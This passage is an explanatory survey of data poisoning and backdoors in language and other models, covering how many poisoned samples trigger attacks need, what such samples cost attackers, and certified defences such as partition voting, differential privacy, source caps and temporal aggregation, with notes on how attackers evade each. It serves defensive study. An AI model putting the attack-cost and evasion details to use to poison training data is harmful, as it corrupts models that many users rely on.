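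a = q / (q + 2) when clean data is scarce relative to what the model must learn, and

a = 2 − 2/q when clean data is plentiful.

For q = 2, the two formulas give 0.5 and 1. When data is scarce, the model has only a few clean examples of each feature, and one poisoned example can overwhelm them. Lowering the poisoning rate then reduces the number of features affected, but not the harm to each affected feature. When data is plentiful, every feature has many clean examples mixed with the poisoned ones, so a lower rate weakens the poison's effect on all features. Simulations of the simplified model matched both formulas.

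General damage depends on the share of the corpus that is poisoned, not on the count alone. If an attacker places K poisoned tokens in a corpus of D tokens, then ε = K/D and the damage is about C × (K/D)^a. For given values of C and a, a fixed amount of poison does less damage in a larger corpus, and an attacker needs ten times as much poison to do the same damage to a corpus ten times larger. But C and a both rose with model size, so a developer can't take their values from a small model and apply them to a large one. Halder and colleagues also acknowledge that the link between their regression model and real language models rests on unproven assumptions.

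This doesn't contradict the result of the 72 models, because Halder and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary text, not whether a trigger worked. A few hundred documents could leave a model's ordinary writing almost unchanged and still teach it to respond to one rare string. The scarce-data case suggests why, since a trigger is a feature with almost no clean examples.

### Count or rate, by the attacker's goal

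| Goal | Amounts tested | Models | Count or rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a rare trigger | 250 documents worked, 100 failed | 600 million to 13 billion parameters, before later training | Count |
| Language switch after a trigger, planted in fine-tuning | 50 to 90 samples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Count |
| Malicious command after a trigger | 250 documents failed, 2,500 had a slight effect, about 500,000 worked | 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, after later training | Unclear |
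| Chosen word in one kind of task, planted in fine-tuning | 10 examples, each seen six times | 2 billion to 32 billion parameters | Not separated |
| False medical claims | 2,000 articles | Trained on 100 billion tokens | Not separated |
| Worse writing in general | A range of rates | 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters | Rate |

There is strong evidence, from both pretraining and fine-tuning, that attacks using simple triggers need a fixed number of poisoned samples. Image models are a partial parallel. Carlini and colleagues needed only 1,000 pictures per target in a dataset of 400 million, but they didn't vary the size of the dataset. Developers have some reason to hope that honest text helps against false claims, at least on well-covered subjects.

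The agent results make it hard to name a single safe number of poisoned samples. Changing the attack's goal from gibberish to a specific command raised the requirement from hundreds of documents to many thousands, but rewriting the poison as plain statements increased its success almost thirtyfold. Attackers can keep trying new wordings on small open models, so a developer who bases a limit on today's published attacks may later face a better-worded attack that needs far fewer samples.

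## Defences that assume a limit on the number of poisoned samples

A developer who can't predict how many samples an attack will need can use a training method that comes with a certificate, which is a proof that the model's answer stays the same as long as the attacker adds or changes no more than a stated number of samples. The certificate covers every attack within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet, which tests against published attacks can't do. But an attacker who can keep adding samples can exceed the limit.

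### Averages and medians

Suppose 1,000 honest people rate a film from 1 to 10, and their average is 6. If the site doesn't check the range and accepts a rating of 1,000,000, that one rating raises the average to about 1,005.

The median, the middle value once all the ratings are in order, is much harder to move. If 200 false ratings of a million each are added to the 1,000 honest ones, the middle of the 1,200 falls between the 600th and 601st, which are both honest. The median rises somewhat but stays within the range of the honest ratings. With 999 false ratings, the median is the highest honest rating, and with 1,001 it is a million.

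Rejecting ratings above 10 would also help, because one false rating could then raise the average by only 0.004. But 1,000 false tens would still raise it from 6 to 8, since the rule doesn't limit the number of false ratings.

Another common method discards the highest 10% and lowest 10% of ratings before averaging. That removes all the false ratings if there are 100, but if there are 200, 80 remain and the average is about 83,000. The developer has to guess the poisoning rate before choosing how much to discard. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) argues that a defence shouldn't depend much on this guess.

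Filters that learn from the data have a similar weakness. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a filter that removes examples far from the centre of their class, using pictures of handwritten ones and sevens. When the filter used the true centres, they proved that the model's error rate would stay below 7% even with 30% poison. A real developer has to calculate the centres from the poisoned data. The researchers could still certify that version with up to 5% poison, but at 30% the attacker could shift the centres and raise the error rate to 40%.

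### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, applied the idea behind the median to whole models. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

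Because the hash depends only on the example itself, adding or deleting an example changes one part and therefore one model. If the developer instead cut an ordered list into k equal pieces, one inserted example could push others across the boundaries and change many parts.

The certificate follows from this. Suppose a models vote for the winning answer and b for the runner-up. In the worst case, each added sample turns one vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up. After r added samples, the winner still has at least a − r votes and the runner-up has at most b + r. The answer can't change as long as

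a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b) / 2.

With 1,000 parts and a vote of 700 to 300, the gap is 400, so the answer is safe against up to 199 added samples. With 200, the vote could be tied, and the tie-breaking rule would decide the outcome. With 201, the attacker could win by 501 to 499. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, and may affect two parts.

To succeed with only 201 samples, an attacker has to put each one in a different part whose model voted for the winning class. An attacker who knows the hash function can adjust each sample until it falls in the right part. If the samples fell at random, the attacker would need about 340.

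*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.

The developer can calculate the certificate without clean data. If models trained on possibly poisoned data vote 700 to 300, and at most 199 of the samples are malicious additions, the same answer would have won without them. But the developer can't tell from the vote whether there are more. Suppose an attacker adds 5,000 samples that fall at random among the 1,000 parts. They reach over 99% of the parts, and if one sample is enough to control a model, nearly every model votes for the attacker's answer. The formula then gives a certificate of more than 490 for a false answer.

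### Why the ceiling is hard to raise

Even a unanimous vote has a gap of k, so the certificate cannot exceed k/2. With 1,000 parts, the ceiling is 500 samples, whether the dataset has 50,000 examples or 50 million. More parts raise the ceiling, but each model then trains on less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows how many insertions or deletions the method could tolerate while still guaranteeing the right answer for half the test images.

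| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy to learn, so models trained on only 20 examples each still agree often enough for splitting the data into more parts to help. On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into 1,000 parts leaves about 50 photographs per model, or five per class. The vote is wrong more often than right, so more than half the images have no guarantee.

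A developer with more data can create more parts without making them smaller. If a model needs 1,000 examples to be useful, a dataset of 50,000 allows 50 parts and a ceiling of 25 poisoned samples. A dataset of 50 million allows 50,000 parts and a ceiling of 25,000. The ceiling is 0.05% of the data in both cases, and the larger dataset requires training 50,000 models.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples for an accurate answer, any defence on a dataset of N examples can tolerate at most about N/n poisoned ones. This is because once one example in n is poisoned, a set just large enough to learn from will typically contain poison. The paper proves the conjecture only for some simplified tasks. If it holds generally, the way to improve a defence is to find models that learn from fewer examples. In the paper's experiments,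 adding altered copies of the training images doubled the certified robustness of the voting method on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on GTSRB, without reducing accuracy.

Splitting a large language model's 15 trillion training tokens into 1,000 parts would leave each smaller model 15 billion, enough for about 750 million parameters under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would have a thousand small models instead of one very large one, and the defence would still tolerate at most 500 poisoned documents, only twice the 250 that Souly and colleagues used.

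The k/2 ceiling assumes that a single sample can always control a model, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many labels an attacker would have to change to alter each model's prediction, and used this to find the fewest changes that would overturn the vote. If ten models agree and each takes 40 changed labels to alter, an attacker needs at least 200 changes to get a tie, not five. On CIFAR-10, this method certified the typical correctly classified image against 219 changed labels with ten parts, compared with 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, the figures were 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200.

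These results weaken the case for splitting data into so many parts, but they apply only to attacks that change labels. The proof does not cover an attacker who adds new examples to a web crawl. The main calculations also treat the networks as infinitely wide, so they are approximations for real networks.

### Certificates for language models

A certificate for a single classification doesn't cover a language model's whole answer, because the model writes one token at a time and each token affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the voting method to text. It distinguishes stability, meaning that no token changes, from validity, meaning that an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to guarantee because many different wordings are harmless.

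Their largest test used an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For the typical request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the dataset, to make the agent call a different tool. This is close to 250, the maximum possible with 500 parts.

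The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% for the model before fine-tuning. But running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but need far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the typical certificate to 163.

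Guarantees for ordinary chatbot answers were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences into 20 parts, which limits any guarantee to at most ten changed examples. If an attacker changed nine, the basic method could guarantee the first token of the answer for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Even with one changed example, it could guarantee only about the first six tokens on average.

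In a separate test, the same 20-part system resisted far more poison than the researchers could certify. They manipulated 10% of the preference data. In the worst case for an ordinary model, the attack succeeded 49% of the time, and voting reduced that to 6%. However, an attacker who knew about the vote might design the poison differently.

These certificates cover only fine-tuning and preference data. All 500 copies in the tool-calling test started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in its pretraining data could affect every copy, leaving no clean copies to outvote it. The paper calls the attacks it covers "unbounded" because the attacker may alter each example in any way, but the certificates still assume a limit on the number of altered examples.

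Chatbot companies also need guarantees for systems that keep learning from users. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who adapt their poison while a model learns. They tested their certificates on a simple reward model, a weighted sum of features from an existing language model. This is still far from certifying a full chatbot.

### Differential privacy

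Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. A common method caps how much each example can change the model and adds random noise during training. This also limits how much a single poisoned sample can influence the model.

The strength of the guarantee depends on a number ε (epsilon). Changing one record can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, applied this limit to poisoning. If an attacker changes k records one after another, each change can multiply the probability again, so

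probability with k changes ≤ e^(k × ε) × probability without them.

With an ε of 0.1, the limit grows quickly:

| Records changed | Largest possible increase in probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 22,026 times |

Suppose that training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a certain bad model. Ten poisoned samples can raise that chance to at most 0.27%. With 70 samples, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Even for an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance, the bound passes 100% at 139 samples. A developer can make ε smaller, but tolerating ten times as many samples at the same level of protection requires an ε ten times lower, which normally means more noise and a less accurate model.

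Real attacks may need more samples than the formula suggests. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, with 317 training examples and an ε of 0.1, changing ten examples did little to help the attacker. The attacks became more effective as the number of changed examples rose from 20 to 100, but they stayed well short of the theoretical limit. The researchers suggest that the limit may be too pessimistic, or that their attacks weren't strong enough.

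More recently, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters using differential privacy to test how this affected its susceptibility to a backdoor planted in text. The formula guarantees little unless ε is small. An ε of 1 already allows a 22,026-fold increase after ten poisoned samples, so only experiments could show whether any protection remains beyond that point.

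*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. At release, it was the largest such model with downloadable weights. Differential privacy is meant to keep the model from leaking individual pieces of training data. Its guarantee also concerns individual pieces, but an attacker who spreads the same claim across a thousand pages changes a thousand pieces.

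### When most of the data is poisoned

Once half the data is false, no method can reliably find the right answer from the data alone. Suppose 1,000 honest ratings cluster around 4, and an attacker adds 1,000 with the same spread around 8. Someone who sees only the 2,000 numbers can't tell which group is honest, because the data would be the same if the honest ratings were the ones around 8.

But the data does narrow the choice to two answers. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) developed this idea, known as list-decodable learning. The method gives a short list of answers, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth.

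The list can be short because few groups can be as large as the honest one. If at least a tenth of the samples are honest, at most ten separate groups can be that large. False samples that resemble the honest ones can shift the honest group's answer only slightly, while those that differ a lot form a separate group, which adds another candidate to the list.

A small amount of trusted data can then show which candidate is right. If someone checks a few ratings and all are close to 4, they can rule out the candidate of 8. Charikar and colleagues estimate that the number of checked examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, because each check can rule out many at once. A list of 1,000 candidates therefore needs about three times as many checks as a list of ten.

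This method still limits the share of poison, because it needs a minimum share of honest data, but it weakens gradually as the attacker adds more poison. If a dataset has 10,000 samples, 1,000 of them honest, and the attacker enlarges it to a million, the honest share falls from 10% to 0.1%, and the list may grow from about ten candidates to 1,000. When the method is used to estimate an average, the possible error grows roughly with one over the square root of the honest share, so in this example it becomes about ten times larger.

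The final estimate can be no more accurate than the best candidate on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods produced only rough candidates, so the estimate was poor even when trusted data was used to choose the best one. The paper studies how to produce lists that contain a more accurate candidate.

None of this is easy to apply to a large language model. The main proofs cover mathematically simpler problems, such as estimating averages and sorting data into groups, and each candidate would be an entire model. Trusted data would also be unlikely to expose a backdoor, because its examples wouldn't contain the trigger.

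### A limit as a price

A certificate can be useful even if the developer does not know how many samples are poisoned, because it gives the minimum number an attacker must add. Ma and colleagues also state their result in this form. To reduce the distance between the model and the attacker's target by a factor of τ, the attacker must change at least (1/ε) × ln τ records, where ln is the natural logarithm. With an ε of 0.1, the attacker must change at least seven records to halve the distance and at least 47 to cut it to a hundredth.

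How much this deters an attacker depends on the price of a sample. Suppose a certificate forces an attacker to place at least 200:

| How the attacker adds samples | Assumed cost | Minimum cost of 200 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Images on expired domains | 0.15 cents per image | $0.30 |
| Comments on open websites | 0.01 cents per attempt, 4% reaching the training set | $0.50 |
| One sample per US phone-verified account | $0.26 per account | $52 |
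| One sample per Japanese phone-verified account | $4.93 per account | $986 |

The certificate makes each attack cost 200 times as much as one that needs a single sample, but a sample costs so little that the total is still very small. Wang and Feizi therefore propose limiting time instead of the number of samples.

The typical certificate can also overstate how many poisoned samples an attacker needs. Under the voting method, each input has its own certificate, and an attacker can target one where the vote is close. If the models split 510 to 490 on some question, eleven samples could be enough to change the answer, even if most other questions would take hundreds.

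The argument is stronger when a developer combines a certificate, which covers small attacks, with detection, which works best against large ones. Together they would cover attacks of every size if the filters reliably caught every attack above the certified number. But filters could easily miss 500 varied pages, and a vote among 1,000 models can't guarantee an answer against that many poisoned pages.

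## Limiting sources, accounts and time instead of samples

Levine and Feizi's voting method assigns documents to models one at a time, so its certificate counts documents. A developer could instead assign whole websites by computing the hash from the domain name. Every page from a domain would then go to the same model, and the domain could influence only one vote, however many pages it had. The same certificate would then count domains, so a vote of 700 to 300 would be safe against 199 hostile domains. The Pravda network's 88 sites, with their 15 million articles, would fall within that limit.

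This makes an attack much more expensive. At an illustrative $10 per domain, the 200 domains needed to tie that vote would cost $2,000, compared with about 30 cents for 200 images on expired domains. But a state-funded publisher can easily afford that, and an attacker needs far fewer domains to change the result of a close vote.

The method also loses knowledge that appears on only one website, because only one model in a thousand learns it and the other 999 outvote it. An attacker who covers an obscure subject on 50 domains could win the vote because the remaining models are guessing.

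A cap takes much less compute, because it needs only one model. If a developer accepts at most L documents per domain, an attacker with D domains can place at most L × D. Common Crawl's limits work this way, but a developer can set a lower L and apply it across many crawls. A cap of 10,000 would have excluded over 96% of the 257,800 articles that DFRLab counted on Pravda's main English portal. That cap would not stop a backdoor that needs 250 documents, since one domain could supply them all. With a cap of 100, an attacker would still need only three domains, and the cap would also discard nearly all of Wikipedia.

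Comments get around both methods because the attacker's text appears on other people's domains. The 6,300 comments that might put 250 poisoned documents into a training set could be posted on 6,300 different websites. Counting domains therefore works only if the developer also uses comment-aware extraction.

### Why grouping samples by source helps

*Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) studied the mathematics of grouping data into batches. Its example is a phone keyboard that learns from millions of people which word a misspelling stands for. Qiao and Valiant expected organised groups to interfere, as people did in 2006 when they used links to make George W. Bush's biography the top search result for "miserable failure".

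Suppose each user answers 100 yes-or-no questions, honest users say yes half the time, and an attacker controls 10% of the users. If the developer pools all the answers, the attacker can raise the share of yes answers from 50% to 55% by answering yes every time. No single answer looks suspicious, because honest users also say yes.

If the developer keeps each user's answers together, a user with 100 yeses stands out, because an honest user will almost never exceed 65 by chance. To blend in, the attacker's users have to stay below about 65, which raises the overall share of yeses to only 51.5%. With 10,000 answers per user, honest users' percentages vary much less, so the same attacker can add only about 0.15 percentage points.

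Qiao and Valiant proved a general version of this. If a share α of the sources is malicious and each source supplies m samples, the best achievable error is roughly

η + α/√m

where η measures how much honest sources differ from one another. Mixing the samples together would leave an error of about α, so with m = 100 grouping makes the attacker's part ten times smaller. With m = 1 it makes no difference, which is bad news for sites where most accounts post once. Collecting data from more sources doesn't help either, because the limit holds even with infinitely many.

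Honest websites differ far more than phone keyboard users do, so η is large for the web. A recipe site and a law journal have almost nothing in common, so an attacker's site can be very unusual without standing out. The proof for the main method also assumes that fewer than one source in 900 is malicious, though Qiao and Valiant say they could relax this somewhat. The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of possible answers. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) is one of several later papers on finding faster methods.

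### From averages to trained models

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, extended the idea to models that learn to predict something. Their method doesn't need to know how many sources are malicious, as long as it is fewer than half:

1. For every pair of sources, find the model whose error rate differs most between the two. That difference is the distance between the sources.
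2. Keep a source if it is close to at least half of the others.
3. Train on everything from the sources that remain.

A malicious source can pass step 2 only if it is close to at least one honest source, and in that case it can't do much harm. With h honest sources, the trained model's error exceeds the best possible error by roughly

1/√(hm) + α/√m.

The formula leaves out constants, so the figures below are useful only for comparison. In each row, 10% of the sources are malicious.

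| Sources | Samples per source | 1/√(hm) | α/√m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 | 0.0205 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 | 0.0133 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0032 | 0.0065 |

The last two rows have the same total number of samples, but the one with fewer, larger sources has about half the error. A developer gets more protection when each source supplies a lot of data.

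Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that a developer who merges all the sources first, as developers normally do with a web crawl, loses the guarantee. With 10% of sources malicious, an attacker can in the worst case push the error above 1.4% at least one time in twenty, however much data the developer collects.

These results no longer hold if an attacker can create enough fake sources. Suppose 100 honest newspapers cover a subject and an attacker sets up 101 sites that agree with one another. The filter keeps the fake sites because each resembles half of the other sources, and it removes the honest newspapers because each resembles fewer than half. The filter can also remove an honest site with unusual content when there is no attack, because the proof assumes that all honest sources draw on the same kind of data.

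The guarantee also covers only average error. A site with 9,990 ordinary pages and ten that contain a rare trigger would look like any other site, and the trained model could have a backdoor even though its average error hardly changed.

### Friendships as a limit on fake accounts

Phone checks raise the price of an account, but only to about 26 cents in the United States. Websites can also give more weight to older or more reputable accounts. The Chinese Wikipedia hoaxer Zhemao met both criteria by taking over an account with nine years of history and earning a genuine award from another editor. Such rules also reduce the influence of newcomers and of people with good reasons not to keep a lasting account, such as patients asking about an illness.

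Social networks have another option, because a fake account can't create a friendship with a real person alone. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, used this in a system called SybilRank:

1. Employees check a small number of accounts and give some "trust" to the real ones.
2. Each account divides its trust equally among its friends, and everyone adds up what they receive. The system repeats this a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the number of users.
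3. The system divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

Fake accounts rank near the bottom because trust reaches them only through their few friendships with real people. The system has to stop early because, after enough rounds, trust would spread evenly across all friendships, including those between fakes.

If the attacker forms g random friendships with real users, the number of fake accounts that rank above real users is at most proportional to g × log n, where n is the number of users. The number of fake accounts doesn't appear in this limit, so the attacker gains little by opening more.

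Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, had 11 million users and 14 full-time employees looking for fake accounts. Only about 5% of the accounts they inspected after user complaints were fake. Nearly all of the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest deserved suspension, as did about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Tuenti had no grounds to suspend the remaining 10%, about 20,000 accounts, so Cao and colleagues recommend using the ranking to choose which accounts people should inspect, not to suspend accounts automatically. Real users whose communities have few links to the checked accounts are most at risk of being ranked too low, so the system is designed to place some trust in every large community.

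An attacker can respond by having the fake accounts befriend more real users. In one simulation, 5,000 fake accounts had 1,500 friendships with a sample of 10,000 Facebook users, and SybilRank ranked a real user above a fake one only 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Attackers can also buy friendships. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) cites a price of $26 or less for connections to 1,000 users.

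Boshmaf's team ran SybilRank at Tuenti again and found that only 43% of the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, far below the earlier result. Fakes may have become better at befriending real people, though other differences between the two trials could also explain the drop. The team's own system, Íntegro, reached 95%. It predicts which real users are likely to accept requests from fakes and gives those users' friendships less weight. An attacker can't easily interfere with that prediction, because it depends on the behaviour of real people.

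Facebook has tested a related method that detects fake accounts sooner. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which uses differences in how people respond to friend requests from fake and real users. It ranked a real new user above a fake one more than 90% of the time, even when both had sent only a few requests.

Social networks that train models on their users' posts could use any of these systems first. The systems are much less useful to a developer who downloads a forum, because the forum may not record friendships and, if it does, the crawler probably won't collect them.

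### Accounts that act alike

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, tried to detect fake participants from what they contributed. They simulated ten honest devices learning to recognise handwritten digits, each with examples of a single digit, and added attackers who labelled 1s as 7s. The model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one attacker and 96.2% with two. Two attackers were enough because only one of the ten honest devices had any examples of 1s.

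Their defence, FoolsGold, adds up all the updates that each device has sent and measures how closely the totals point in the same direction. It then gives device i a weight that starts from

1 − (its highest similarity to any other device)

and pushes weights near 0 or 1 further towards those extremes. Devices that work towards the same false result send similar updates, so their weights fall to almost nothing. An older defence, Multi-Krum, has to assume a maximum number of attackers and fails when they exceed 33% of the devices. FoolsGold needs no such number, and it stopped an attack in which 990 fake devices faced ten honest ones.

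FoolsGold worked worst against a single attacker, because it looks for updates that resemble each other. Fung and colleagues suggest combining it with Multi-Krum to handle that case. They also tested attackers who know how FoolsGold works. Two fake devices can add opposite random noise to their updates, which makes the updates look different but cancels out when the server adds them together. FoolsGold defeated this attack when it compared only the parts of the model that matter most for its predictions. A more careful attacker can send poison only when the fake devices' updates look different enough. At the strictest setting that Fung and colleagues describe, this attacker would need at least ten fake devices for every honest device that opposes the attack. FoolsGold made the attack harder, but someone with enough accounts could still carry it out.

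FoolsGold wrongly penalised one honest device in a test on network traffic, but it kept working when honest devices had similar images. The server must also see each device's update, so FoolsGold can't work with secure aggregation, a privacy technique that hides individual updates. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of devices, so a thousand devices need about 500,000 comparisons and a million need about 500 billion. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) confirmed that FoolsGold resists fake participants much better than plain averaging, but criticised it for scaling poorly.

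FoolsGold gives less weight to participants who agree too closely, while the filter of Konstantinov and colleagues removes sources that agree with too few others. A developer could use both, but an attacker would then try to create fake sources that resemble honest ones more than they resemble each other. A language model can easily write text with that kind of variety.

### Counting time

Wang and Feizi argue that the number of poisoned samples is the wrong thing to limit because it no longer measures an attacker's effort. An attacker can create web posts and extra accounts so easily that the attack may exceed a defence's limit within a short time. But the attacker cannot go back and start posting earlier, they note.

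Wang and Feizi give each sample a birth date, which is when it became available for collection. A company can record when its users created something, use the upload date on a third-party website, or use the date when its crawler first saw the sample. They assume that an attacker can't set these dates directly. The attacker can still choose when to post, or block a genuine sample and submit it again later.

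If the developer stops collecting data at time t_end, then

earliness = t_end − (date of the first poisoned sample) + 1

duration = (date of the last poisoned sample) − (date of the first) + 1.

Suppose collection ends in month 60 and the poisoned samples date from months 51 to 54. The attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of four, however many samples it used. Genuine samples that the attacker removed count the same as added ones.

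### Temporal aggregation

Wang and Feizi's defence is a vote among models from different periods:

1. Divide the data by birth date, for example into months.
2. Each month, train one new model on the latest n months of data.
3. Answer each question with a majority vote of the latest k models.

With n = 1 and k = 24, two years of monthly models vote. An attack that began at most six months ago can have poisoned only the six newest models. If the other 18 voted 15 to 3 for "politics" over "world news", "politics" would win 15 to 9 even if the attacker controlled all six. When all 24 models agree, the answer is safe against attacks that began up to 11 months ago. An attack that began 12 months ago could force a tie.

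Attacks of limited duration are harder to rule out, because they may have happened at any time. If each model trains on n months of data, an attack that lasts τ months can affect τ + n − 1 models. A four-month attack can affect four models if n is 1, but 15 if n is 12. The developer has to check that the answer would stay the same whichever month the attack started.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines that the news site HuffPost published from February 2012 to December 2017. The task was to put each headline into one of 41 categories. They tested on the last 35 months, classifying each month's headlines with models trained only on earlier months.

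With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, the method guaranteed a "sizable share" of the answers against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. It was only slightly less accurate than a single model trained on the latest month, which classified 54.09% of headlines correctly.

That small loss partly reflects the choice of data. News goes out of date, so a single model often did better with less of it:

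| Category | Trained on the latest month | Trained on the latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.09% | 53.15% |
| World news | 59.00% | 25.56% |
| Politics | 62.13% | 53.96% |
| Travel | 52.30% | 62.26% |
| College | 42.30% | 57.28% |

Dividing data by month reduces model performance more in subjects such as travel, where older data stays useful. The same would probably be true of medicine and mathematics.

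Voting required little extra training because a company that updates its classifier every month can keep the old versions. A large language model wouldn't offer the same saving, since training a new one from scratch every month would be extremely expensive. The headline models took little compute to train because each added only a final layer to RoBERTa, an existing language model that they all shared. Poison in RoBERTa's own training data could therefore have affected every vote, and the dates of the headlines would offer no protection.

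### Are the dates reliable?

HuffPost sets the dates on its articles, and outside contributors can't change them. On the open web, an attacker may publish the page themselves and can then put any date on it.

An attacker who buys an expired domain also breaks the assumption if the developer dates the web address instead of its content. A picture downloaded from a 2021 list of links may have been put there by a new owner in 2026. If the developer gives it the list's date, the poison appears five years older than it is. Models that should have been safe may then have trained on it. A comment posted this year under a 2015 article causes the same problem if it is given the article's date.

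The safest date to use is when a crawler first collected the exact content, because an attacker can't backdate it. A developer can check this date by comparing hashes with older crawls. But legitimate pages change often, and every change would give a page a new date. Under a strict rule, about 62% of the CC3M images still online in 2023 would count as new. An old article would also become new whenever someone commented on it, so much of the web would be dated to the most recent months. Dating each paragraph separately might reduce the problem, but it would take more work and separate sentences from their context.

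### Attackers who start early

A patient attacker doesn't need to falsify any dates. The Pravda network began in April 2022, so by November 2026 it had been publishing for 56 months. To guarantee protection against an attack that began that long ago, temporal aggregation would need at least 113 monthly models, covering more than nine years, and all of them would have to agree. Most of those models would be badly out of date on a subject such as world news.

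The gap between theory and practice may be smaller than this suggests. DFRLab found only 37 pages from the English Pravda site in Common Crawl as of November 2024. Formally, the attack's earliness is measured from the first poisoned page the crawler collected, but 37 pages on varied subjects would probably have had little effect on the older models.

Waiting costs an attacker little, since a domain needs only a small yearly fee. The main drawback for the attacker is the risk of discovery. Wang and Feizi point out that forcing attackers to start earlier gives detection methods more data, and that an attacker would gain little if the developer could reverse the attack soon after it succeeded. The French agency Viginum exposed the Pravda network 22 months after its launch. That is twice the 11-month maximum for 24 models, so a developer relying on both defences would still have had a gap of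 nearly a year.

### What developers disclose about their sources

All these limits require a developer to know where and when it collected each sample. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, using the format in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should name the crawlers, give the collection period and describe the scraped content. Providers must also list the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

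The rules mainly serve copyright holders. A list of the largest domains would leave out most networks of small sites, and readers can't learn from any of these items whether a developer limits how much data it takes from each source.

So far, most companies have disclosed less than the template asks for. AIAL, a research group that grades the summaries, reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but didn't give the version, so an outsider couldn't tell which months of the web a model had trained on. AIAL has since found 80 summaries and 46 models that it thinks should have one but don't. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Mythos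 5.1 and Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. Apertus, a Swiss open model, gets an A and an A+.

These grades measure what companies publish, and a company may keep much better records internally. Open developers' records are easier to check. Ai2, which built Olmo 3, says that it released every dataset used to create the model and that users can trace the model's behaviour back to its training data. Oumi's documentation for the earlier Dolma corpus lists fields for each document's source, its creation date and the date it was added to the dataset. All three are optional, so a developer can group or cap documents by source only where the source field is filled in. For temporal aggregation, the date added is safer than the creation date because the dataset's builders set it themselves.
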